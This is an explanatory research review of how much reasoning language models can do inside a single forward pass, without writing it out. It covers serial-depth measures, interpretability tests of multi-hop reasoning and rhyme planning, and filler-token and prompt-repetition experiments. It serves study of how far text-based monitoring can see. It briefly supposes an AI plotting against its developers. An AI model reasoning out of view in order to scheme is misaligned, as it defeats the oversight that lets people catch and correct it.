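*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines the Redwood group's measure, NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so adding two numbers and setting a negative result to zero counts as one step instead of two. A circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates.

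The measure counts a point as readable only if the model learned to produce its tokens by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. A point does not count if developers added tokens with no human meaning, or trained the model to use ordinary tokens as a code for another kind of data. Reasoning that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback because the test lets a developer calculate the depth of a design before training it.

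For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a context of *S* tokens, they estimate the depth as roughly

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. If *d* is 4,000, each layer contributes 65 when the context is one token long and 95 when it is a billion tokens long. Doubling the number of layers doubles the whole estimate, whereas doubling the width or the context adds only a few levels per layer. It is therefore no surprise that Sheffield and colleagues found a strong correlation between NLS depth and the number of layers across open models.

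They also found that depth has grown slowly. Among open models, it rises roughly as *N*^0.26, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, so a model with 16 times as many active parameters would be about twice as deep. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year, and *N* grows with the square root of compute, depth will increase by a factor of about 1.22 a year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The depths of closed models are secret, though Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

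Two open models from Chinese developers are deeper than their layer counts suggest. Kimi-K3 replaces some ordinary attention with a mechanism that carries a running state from token to token, which does lengthen the chain of dependent operations. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 levels of depth come from a routine that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers. The routine has no learned parameters and could hardly contain any reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues treat this result as a flaw in their measure. It is also a reason not to rank models by depth alone.

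### Does an unusual idea need a long chain?

These results seem to support a simple argument. Hard problems take many dependent steps, and a single forward pass has room for only a few. So if a model solves a hard problem in an unexpected way, it must have found the solution by writing out intermediate steps.

The claim that a forward pass is shallow holds up fairly well. The number of dependent steps that fit in one pass has a limit, which barely changes with prompt length and has risen slowly over the years. That limit may still allow a good number of steps, as the cups example shows, but not the thousands that a long derivation might need.

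The claim that hard problems need long serial work is much weaker, because "hard" has two meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it for tasks that benefit from a lot of serial computation, which makes the claim true by definition. Some important tasks are hard in this sense, such as planning a sequence of actions with uncertain results, which low-depth circuits can't do in general if widely believed conjectures hold. But people usually call a problem hard because experts have failed to solve it. The Erdős problem was hard in the usual sense, partly because, according to Tao, everyone began with the same slightly wrong move. A problem can stay unsolved for decades because people start in the wrong place, even if the right starting point is only a few steps away.

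We can't use complexity theory to determine which sense applies to the Erdős problem. The theory classifies infinite families of questions by how the work needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. The Erdős conjecture is a single question, and a circuit that always outputs one fixed answer to it needs almost no depth because the answer is built in, as in a lookup table.

Noticing that a technique suits a problem may be mostly parallel work. In each layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the feed-forward block has 21,504 hidden units, which all compare the vector at the current position with their own weights at once, within 14 levels of depth. A circuit could pick out the strongest response in another 15 levels. If training had produced a group of units that respond to logarithms combined with divisibility and make the von Mangoldt function more probable, a model like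 this could suggest that function in a single pass. Considering thousands of other techniques at the same time would add very little depth. The depth limit therefore allows such a suggestion, but nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 Pro found its method this way.

Recognition also has limits. A model that knows a thousand techniques can compare them all in parallel, but there are a billion ways to apply three of them in order, and each further step multiplies that number by a thousand. Some approaches also look unpromising until someone has worked through several stages. Ideas of either kind probably need a long chain of dependent steps, and a model that can't extend the chain another way would have to write it out. Similarly, Sheffield and colleagues write that an AI system that might plot against its developers can consider many strategies in parallel, but may eventually have to develop one and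 revise it.

In the Erdős proof, choosing to divide by *q* with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n* is one short step from a familiar identity. Showing that the reversed chain passes through each large *n* with nearly the right probability takes a calculation, and turning that calculation into a proof takes more work. GPT-5.4 Pro probably needed written text for this part, but the 80 minutes of logged reasoning don't establish whether it also needed text to come up with the chain. It may have proposed the chain in the first minute and spent the rest checking it, or it may have reached the chain only after many failed written attempts.

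## What has been found inside a single forward pass

A forward pass can perform some dependent steps, and researchers have looked for them in real networks, mostly with questions that require two facts. One example is "The mother of the singer of *Superstition* is", where the right answer is Lula and neither the prompt nor the answer mentions the singer, Stevie Wonder. A model that answers immediately may have identified the singer and then his mother, or it may have gone straight from the song to the answer because some page in its training data mentioned both. Researchers call each lookup a hop and Stevie Wonder the bridge entity. A model that makes both hops without writing the singer's name has done latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps exist only in the network's internal states.

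### Reading a state and replacing it

The simplest way to check whether the network represents Stevie Wonder is the logit lens, which Chen and colleagues used to find the layer at which a token settles. It applies the network's final matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "Stevie" gets one of the highest scores after layer 15 of 28, the network has probably represented the singer by that layer, because the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

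The logit lens works fairly well near the top of the network but poorly lower down, where a layer may encode the same concept differently. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change to the vector at layer ℓ would change the top-layer vector at the same position and at every later one. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix, *J*, for each layer. The lens then turns a vector *h* into probabilities:

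softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)),

where norm is the network's final normalisation, *W* is its final matrix, and softmax is the standard formula that turns scores into probabilities. If *J* leaves *h* unchanged, this is the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens also picks up words that the model is disposed to say at some point after the next token.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two lenses on Minerva-7B, an open model. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens showed the names of rival painters at 16 per cent of the network's depth, while the logit lens showed nothing related. From 64 per cent onwards, the two readings were almost identical.

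A lens reveals some of the information in a vector, but the model may not use that information, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns about its own lens readings. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. An experimenter could run the model on the *Superstition* question and on the same question about *Imagine*, whose singer, John Lennon, had a mother called Julia. The experimenter would then copy a vector from the *Imagine* run into the same layer and position of the *Superstition* run and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes from Lula to Julia, the answer depends on something in that vector, and the change in each answer's probability measures how much.

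Copying a whole vector can't show whether the singer mattered or only the song, because the vector may contain information about both. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swap the amounts of just two concepts. If a vector contained 3 units of "Wonder" and 0.2 of "Lennon", they would change it to contain 0.2 of "Wonder" and 3 of "Lennon", and leave everything else alone.

One of their experiments shows why a lens reading isn't enough. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. They then replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results on eight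 passages followed the same pattern. The model apparently used this representation to answer questions about the language, and something else to write in it.

### The order in which facts appear

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys work from 2024 suggesting that the two hops happen in sequence. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second hop. Biran and colleagues found that early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it to find the answer. Many wrong answers came from a first hop that finished too late. This fits the way information moves through the network, from earlier layers to later ones. If the network identifies Stevie Wonder only at layer 20, it is too late to use facts about his family stored in layer 12.

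Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the layers above it again. For up to 66 per cent of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one copy produced the right answer. Back-patching wouldn't necessarily raise accuracy by that much in practice, because someone has to know the answer to pick the copy that works. But the result suggests that the weights often held both facts and the model ran out of suitable layers in which to combine them. Writing down the singer's name would have sent it back to the first layer without back-patching.

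Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that the neat sequence breaks down in longer chains. They studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, two small open models from 2021 and 2024, on questions with two to four hops. They kept only questions where the model got both the full chain and every separate hop right. Their main tool, Patchscopes, copies a vector into a placeholder in a different prompt, and the text that the model then generates indicates what the vector contained. For each entity, they recorded the earliest layer at which it turned up. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, on 275 four-hop questions:

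| Where they read the vector | First bridge | Second bridge | Third bridge | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the subject's name | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| End of the question | 19.4 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

At the end of the question, the final answer appeared first, and even earlier than the first bridge did at the subject's name. If the hops ran in sequence, the final answer would have appeared last.

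Liu and colleagues explain this as recall followed by selection. Shallow feed-forward blocks recall many facts associated with the words in the question, possibly including the answer, and deeper attention layers pick out the relevant ones. They compare the early appearance of the answer to an intuition. But the answer could also appear early because the model is guessing. If a four-hop question asks for a continent, for example, there are few possible answers, and a model may favour the right one before it has worked out any of the bridges.

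Liu and colleagues found no inversion in two-hop questions, the kind most earlier studies used. It also isn't clear in their GPT-J averages for four-hop questions, where the first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 at the subject's name and the answer appeared at layer 9.5 at the end of the question. That comparison used only 42 questions. Patchscopes readings from shallow layers are also noisy, although the Llama 3 result held after two kinds of filtering.

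Intermediate steps appear in a clearer order in arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and used the Jacobian lens to read the vectors at the last position. The number 21 ranked first about 71 per cent of the way up the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the calculation depended on the same depths. Few web pages are likely to link this sum to 49, so the model probably had to calculate it. Perhaps the steps follow a stricter order when each depends on the previous result than when a model can reach the answer by association.

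### Whether the answer depends on the bridge

The most direct test of a two-hop answer is to change the bridge and see whether the answer changes to match. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered Austin.

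To find the intermediate steps, researchers built an approximate copy of the network in which 30 million features replaced the feed-forward blocks. Each feature is a unit that is usually inactive and often responds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features strengthened which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely output.

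The copy might work differently from the original, so the researchers tested the steps in the original network. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a question about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. The tracing also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which the model used at the same time as the two-step route.

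This example is a carefully chosen success. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how general the effect is. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the top answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

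Swapping the bridge (such as "spider") worked in layers about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer (such as "8") directly, so the model seems to have used the bridge before it had the answer. If swapping the bridge worked only because the vector for "spider" contained a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, got a different result on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. His replication is part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout than swapping the bridge. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. The network may represent Paris roughly as a general "Frenchness" plus the idea of a capital city. A model asked for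 the capital of the country that makes champagne could then find the two parts in parallel and add them, without a second hop. He thinks this explanation is unlikely for the Claude models because of the difference in depth. It remains possible for Qwen, so his test doesn't establish that Qwen reasoned in two steps.

### Memorised links between question and answer

Sceptics argue that much of what looks like multi-hop reasoning is a memorised link between the first item and the last. A biography of Stevie Wonder's mother might mention *Superstition*, and a model could learn to connect her to the song without using Wonder as the intermediate step. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Ju and colleagues that traced some failures of knowledge editing (changing a fact stored in the weights) to "shortcut neurons", which link the first entity directly to the last. Liu and colleagues cite another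 study in which models could still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers removed their knowledge of the first hop.

Models use shortcuts in arithmetic too. Lin and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that models often treated the order of operations as irrelevant, which works for addition but not for subtraction. The models did well on problems with a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

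One way to exclude memorised links is to remove the questions that allow them. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which another group led by Yang used Patchscopes to separate these questions from the rest. The model built a representation of the bridge entity when it was really reasoning, but not on questions prone to shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three. Pan and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent ability is illusory. But the model kept about a third of its performance, and it should have lost nearly all of it if it relied only on memorised links.

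Another control is to swap the bridge, for example by replacing Texas with California. A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer Sacramento after this change. Such a swap shows that a two-step route exists and can determine the answer, though the memorised link might have been enough for the original question.

Researchers can control the training data completely if they train a small model from scratch. Wang and colleagues did this with invented symbolic facts, so they could test the model on combinations that were not in its training data. According to Pan and colleagues, the model first memorised its training examples and learned a general two-hop procedure only much later. Ye and colleagues found a similar progression with a further stage, in which the model learned to combine facts from outside the range of the training examples.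 This took longer still, and the second hop remained a weak point. These experiments are good evidence that a transformer can learn to join facts in one pass. They also suggest that it does worst with facts it was not trained to combine.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*, seem to report a much lower rate of genuine reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, 500 school word problems, and it got 61 per cent right. They classify only 18.4 per cent of those correct answers as coming from stable, faithful reasoning. The classification depends on a score they devised, which combines the similarity of internal states across two runs, the number of layers at which the size of the states jumps, and how the model uses its depth.

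This score is too unreliable to support the figure. A layer counts as a jump if its change is in the top quarter of the changes on that problem, so a 28-layer model makes seven jumps on every problem, easy or hard. Sahoo and colleagues report seven jumps both with and without step-by-step prompting and treat the match as a finding about the model, but it follows from their definition. They also report that correct answers had a higher average score than wrong ones (0.79 against 0.56) and that the score correlated negatively with correctness. These two results can't both be true of the same data. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics have no formal theoretical basis and that they tested one family of models on a small part of the benchmark. Their general warning still holds, because a right answer on a benchmark can come from an unsound process, such as a lookup table that happens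 to contain the answer.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes represents possible rhymes before starting the second line, rather than improvising until the last word and then looking for one. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two.

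They suppressed both candidates at the line break and activated a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed which word the model was likely to end the line with. The same intervention at any other position in the line had no such effect. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or their method may have missed the plan.

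A plan may also affect the words that lead up to the rhyme. Gurnee and colleagues used the opening "The soldier marched into the night," which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When they replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the word before the rhyme depended on a rhyme the model hadn't yet written. Nanda finds this example persuasive, although his attempt to reproduce the poetry results on Qwen failed, as did his attempt with arithmetic. He says he may have made a mistake in his experiments, or the model may be less capable.

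These experiments involve more than one forward pass. The network picks candidate rhymes at the line break and produces the last word several passes later, and nothing in the text shows the choice until then. In the carrot poem, the planning features were active only at the line break, so later positions probably retrieved the plan by attending to the keys and values stored there. An idea can therefore influence a whole line before it appears in the text.

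The limit on depth still applies to the plan. A model can carry a decision forward for many tokens without stating it, but it has to write something down to run the decision through all of its layers again and develop it further.

### A shared workspace and what bypasses it

The two-hop and rhyming results may have a common explanation. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Claude models keep a small set of representations that many parts of the network can write to and read from. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a few selected items available to many specialised processes at once. This matters for the question of depth because it would let one part of the network work out a result and a quite different part use it in the same pass.

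To test this, they swapped "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, main language or continent. If every operation reads the same representation, the same swap should change every answer to match. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Some concepts therefore seem to have a shared format, but either the lens doesn't capture it reliably or the model doesn't always use it.

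The workspace carries recognisable content from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way up the network's layers, where it accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the vectors. About 25 of the lens's word directions are active at a typical position. Many are near-synonyms, and Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, estimate in their commentary that these amount to around six coherent ideas.

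This small part has a disproportionate effect on multi-hop answers. Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each bridge entity without using the lens, by averaging the vectors from prompts that implied it. They then split each representation into the part inside the workspace, which explained about 10 to 15 per cent of its variation, and the remainder. Swapping only the workspace part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28 per cent. That figure fell to 6 per cent when they also stopped the remainder from influencing the workspace.

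Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest workspace directions at every position. When they did this across the largest number of layers they tested, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice factual questions barely fell. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They interpret this to mean that writing out the steps replaces work the model would otherwise have done in the workspace.

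The evidence for some kind of internal working memory is now fairly strong. Nanda accepts that it exists, and he reproduced several of the simpler results on Qwen. He is less sure about the details and expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false alarms. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, a limit that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also lists. Its output is an unstructured list, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider is the thing with eight legs. Nanda adds that lenses based on words may work less well on models trained to reason in internal states.

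### From a rhyme to a new method

Answering a two-hop question is very different from thinking of a new proof. The *Superstition* question specifies the steps, which are to find a singer and then the singer's mother. Price's prompt described the objects in the Erdős problem but not what to do with them. Mathematicians struggled mainly with choosing the first move, which a two-hop question supplies.

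Planning a rhyme is closer to finding a mathematical method, because the model has to come up with the target word itself. It finds candidates and chooses earlier words that lead to one of them, much as someone might think of a method first and then work out the steps. But few words rhyme with "grab it", most of them would make an acceptable line, and the model has been trained on a huge number of couplets. A mathematical method has to fit the problem exactly, and the model may need a long calculation to check whether it does.

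Noticing that a sum over primitive sets calls for the von Mangoldt function may be most like the unprompted recognition that Gurnee and colleagues found. When the model had read only a protein's amino acid sequence, the lens revealed the protein's biological function. In other tests it revealed a bug in a piece of code, and signs that some search results contained a hidden attack on the model. In each case, the network identified something that the prompt didn't name, before the model had written anything about it. But the training data differ, because biologists have published many protein sequences along with their functions, whereas specialists had apparently never connected the von Mangoldt function with the primitive sets problem in the right way. Ye and colleagues' small models were weakest at this kind of unpractised combination, though a frontier model trained on far more text may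 be better at it.

None of these experiments examined a model at the moment it came up with a method that experts had missed. The Jacobian lens might not reveal such a moment anyway, because "von Mangoldt" is probably several tokens long, and the useful idea, dividing *n* by *q* with a particular probability, is a relation between several things. The lens might show "prime" and "log" whether the network had found the new chain or was only processing the question. Checking would also require access to the model's internal states, which only OpenAI has for GPT-5.4 Pro.

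## What changes when only the number of tokens changes

Testing whether length alone affects a model's performance requires adding tokens that contain nothing about the problem. Researchers have mainly done this in two ways. Putting a few dozen dots between a question and its answer can help a large model answer correctly, while putting thousands of blank spaces between the facts and the question usually makes a model do worse.

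### Dots after the question

Early experiments with filler tokens found no benefit. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* describes work at Redwood Research in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better on maths problems when they first wrote something irrelevant, such as "a b c d e".

These models might have been incapable of using filler, or they might never have learned how. To find out which, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a version of the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero. The model had to say whether a list of short digit strings contained three whose digits in every place added up to a multiple of ten. With dots before the answer, it learned to do this with 100 per cent accuracy. Without dots it did much worse, and the gap widened as the lists got longer, even though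 the models without dots had five times as many training steps.

At each dot, the model can add up one pair of items and, in the next layer, check for a third that completes the match. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included worked solutions that broke every problem into the same independent pieces. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people reason, were not enough. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the commercial models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although the transformer design did not rule it out.

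Larger models have since picked up the ability without special training. Redwood Research found that the most capable models answer two-hop and three-hop questions much better with filler that counts from 1 to 300. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18 to 34 per cent. Outsiders can't inspect Gemini's internal states, so the paper studies two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

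Each model received a question, then some filler, then the word "Answer:", with an instruction to reply with the answer alone. The prompt began with five worked examples in the same format. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without filler and with it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
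| Two facts added together | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| A letter of an unnamed word | The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | If *bec* = 50 and *cad* = 2*bec* − 21, what is 2*cad* − 29? | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

The equations are the best evidence that filler helps with calculation, because the model has no facts to recall and the random numbers make a memorised answer very unlikely. In the example, it has to get from 50 to 100, then to 79, 158 and 129. The prompt also includes irrelevant variables. Kimi K2 had an easier version of this task, so its scores in the last row aren't comparable with DeepSeek's.

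Counting filler improved DeepSeek V3's accuracy on two facts by only about three percentage points. It corrected 135 of the model's 1,500 answers, so it must also have made many correct answers wrong. The effect isn't universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task, from 43 to 47 per cent, and not at all on addition.

Kimi K2.5, which its developer trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler tokens when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. Its score rose from 39 to 48 per cent on two-fact questions and from 31 to 46 per cent on equations. When instructed to write 25 counting tokens as its own filler, the model did so in 71 per cent of attempts, and in those attempts its score on equations rose from 28.7 to 45.8 per cent.

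Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, by about ten percentage points on the one-fact task, so an irregular sequence may interfere. Accuracy generally rose as the filler got longer, then levelled off, and fell when the filler was very long.

Filler placed before the question gave no improvement, as expected from how information flows through a transformer. This also counts against the idea that any longer prompt improves the model's answers.

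### What the model keeps in the dots

To see how the filler helps, Brauer and colleagues first measured the model's attention. Without filler, DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8 per cent, in layer 40, and most of the rest went to the instructions and worked examples. With filler, attention to the question in that layer fell to 3 or 4 per cent, while the filler received 13 per cent with ten dots and 18 per cent with a hundred. The dots attended to the question and to earlier dots. Much of the information that had come to the answer position directly from the question now seemed to reach it through the dots.

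Next, they used the logit lens to look for intermediate results at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model got the answer right, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, the two atomic numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had apparently retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

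To check that the model used the information stored at the dots, the researchers applied activation patching. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's and Elizabeth I's ages at death, and copied the keys and values at the dots from one run into the other without changing the visible text.

Across 500 such pairs with a hundred dots each, the transplanted question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. On equations, the transplanted equation's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it 6.4 per cent of the time. The transplant changed the model's reply to an equation in about a third of cases, but usually to a number other than the transplanted equation's answer. The contents of the dots therefore affect the answer but don't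 fully determine it, as one would expect, since the model can still read the original question.

A finer test supports the lens readings. With 50 dots, transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens most often found the first of two atomic numbers produced 93 per cent of the rise in ranking that came from transplanting all the filler. Transplanting the remaining 41 positions had little effect and never made the model give the other question's answer.

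Dots help with equations even though they add parallel computation and each step of an equation depends on the one before. They can help because the equations need only a few steps, which can fit into the layers of one forward pass. Brauer and colleagues compared lens readings for 500 questions and found that the intermediate values appeared at the same relative depths with and without filler. The model worked through all of them at the answer position when there was no filler, but spread them over many positions when there was. When the model wrote out its steps instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

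The dots therefore seem to give the model more room for a short calculation, without letting it do a longer one. Separate positions might, for example, keep two numbers from interfering with each other. Brauer and colleagues warn that their comparison is visual and covers a single task, but it is consistent with the theory of padding described earlier.

### Saying the same thing twice

Another way to lengthen a prompt without adding facts is to repeat it. A model processes text from left to right, so if a prompt contains a list of fifty names followed by "What's the 25th name?", the model processes the names before it reaches the question. If the prompt appears twice, the model can use the question in the first copy when it processes each name in the second.

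*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tried this on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the list of names from 21 to 97 per cent. Across 70 combinations of model and test, it produced 47 significant improvements and no significant losses. At the paper's lenient significance threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant differences, roughly half of them losses. Chance may therefore account for some individual improvements, but it can't explain the overall pattern.

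Two other results also fit the explanation. In multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than after it. Repetition made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 improvements, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which would already give the model a second copy of it.

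As a control, Leviathan and colleagues added periods until the prompt was as long as the repeated version. This didn't improve performance, although Brauer and colleagues had found that dots in the same position, after the question, did help. Both experiments included DeepSeek V3. Several differences might explain the disagreement. Brauer and colleagues showed the model five examples with filler and chose small calculations that it could almost do at once. Leviathan and colleagues used broader tests and told the models to ignore the periods. Most of their models were also older or smaller than those that gain most from filler. Neither experiment shows which difference matters, but together they suggest that blank tokens help much less reliably than repeating the prompt.

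Redwood Research found that repeating a multi-hop question helps the most capable models about as much as adding filler tokens does. The second copy also adds positions after the first, so a model that can use blank positions might benefit from both the repeated text and the extra positions.

Repeating a long prompt takes a lot of compute. *PARTREP (2026)* presents a method that repeats only selected tokens but needs separate training for each model.

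### Blank space before the question

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took problems that models could usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the two. In the simplest task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the model had to add three of them. The other tasks came from standard tests of school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and programming.

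Researchers tested whether models failed because they couldn't find the evidence or because they couldn't use it. They separately asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact recitations as correct. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the evidence and the question, Llama could still recite 97 per cent of the multiple-choice problems, the same proportion as without the essays, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2 to 39 per cent.

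Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9 to 85 percentage points "despite perfect retrieval". Both figures match results with essays as the padding. The largest loss was Llama's on the sum of three variables, but its recitation score also fell there, from 100 to 83 per cent, so retrieval was no longer perfect. Llama also lost only 5.4 points on school mathematics with 7,500 tokens of padding, which is below the reported range. The recitation test doesn't entirely rule out a failure to find the evidence, because a model that can recite a passage on request may still fail to consult it properly while solving a problem.

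Essays may distract a model with their content, so Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with blank spaces. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 spaces between evidence and question:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | −48.0 | −28.0 | 0.0 | −4.8 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics | −7.0 | −30.0 | −7.0 | −6.0 | +6.2 |
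| Multiple choice | −20.2 | −14.0 | −1.0 | −67.6 | −3.9 |
| Programming | −31.7 | −11.0 | −3.1 | −4.8 | −1.8 |

Both small models lost accuracy on every task. The commercial models usually lost much less, with clear exceptions. GPT-4o and Gemini added three variables perfectly at every length, and Gemini did better at school mathematics with the blank spaces than without them.

The Claude column should be read with caution. Its results for variables and programming are identical at every length, which is probably a copying error. On multiple choice, Claude's accuracy fell from 82.2 to 14.6 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing randomly among four options. A model that had only become worse at the questions should still do about as well as chance. Claude may instead have stopped answering in the required format, in which case the drop would be weak evidence about its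 reasoning.

The most surprising test masked the padding, so that Llama and Mistral could attend only to the evidence and the question. The distance between the evidence and the question stayed the same as before. Masked tokens can't distract the model or take a share of its attention, yet with 30,000 of them, Llama lost 50 points on the sum of three variables and 21.1 on multiple choice, and Mistral lost 34 and 11.8. The likely cause is distance, since both models' attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. Du and colleagues connect the loss to a bias towards certain positions that models acquire in training.

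However, the distance between evidence and question can't be the whole explanation. In another version, the researchers put the blank spaces first and kept the evidence right next to the question. With 30,000 spaces, Llama still lost between 7.1 and 20 points, depending on the task, and Mistral between 7.9 and 17. These spaces weren't masked, so they could have drawn attention away from the evidence. The paper's effect of "length alone" may therefore combine at least two effects, distance and competition for attention.

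The model can still use the evidence once the padding is removed. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence and then answer from a new prompt that contained only the recitation and the question. When 26,250 tokens of essays padded the original prompt, this method raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent, close to the 70.6 per cent it scored with no padding.

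The size of the loss probably doesn't carry over to current frontier models. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini suggest that some larger models lost much less than the small ones.

### Finding a value after working out where to look

More recent work on small models found that a model's own reasoning can make earlier text harder for it to use. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a long list of keys, each with a random string of characters as its value. In one version of the task, the prompt stated which key to look up, and in the other the model had to solve a maths problem to get the key.

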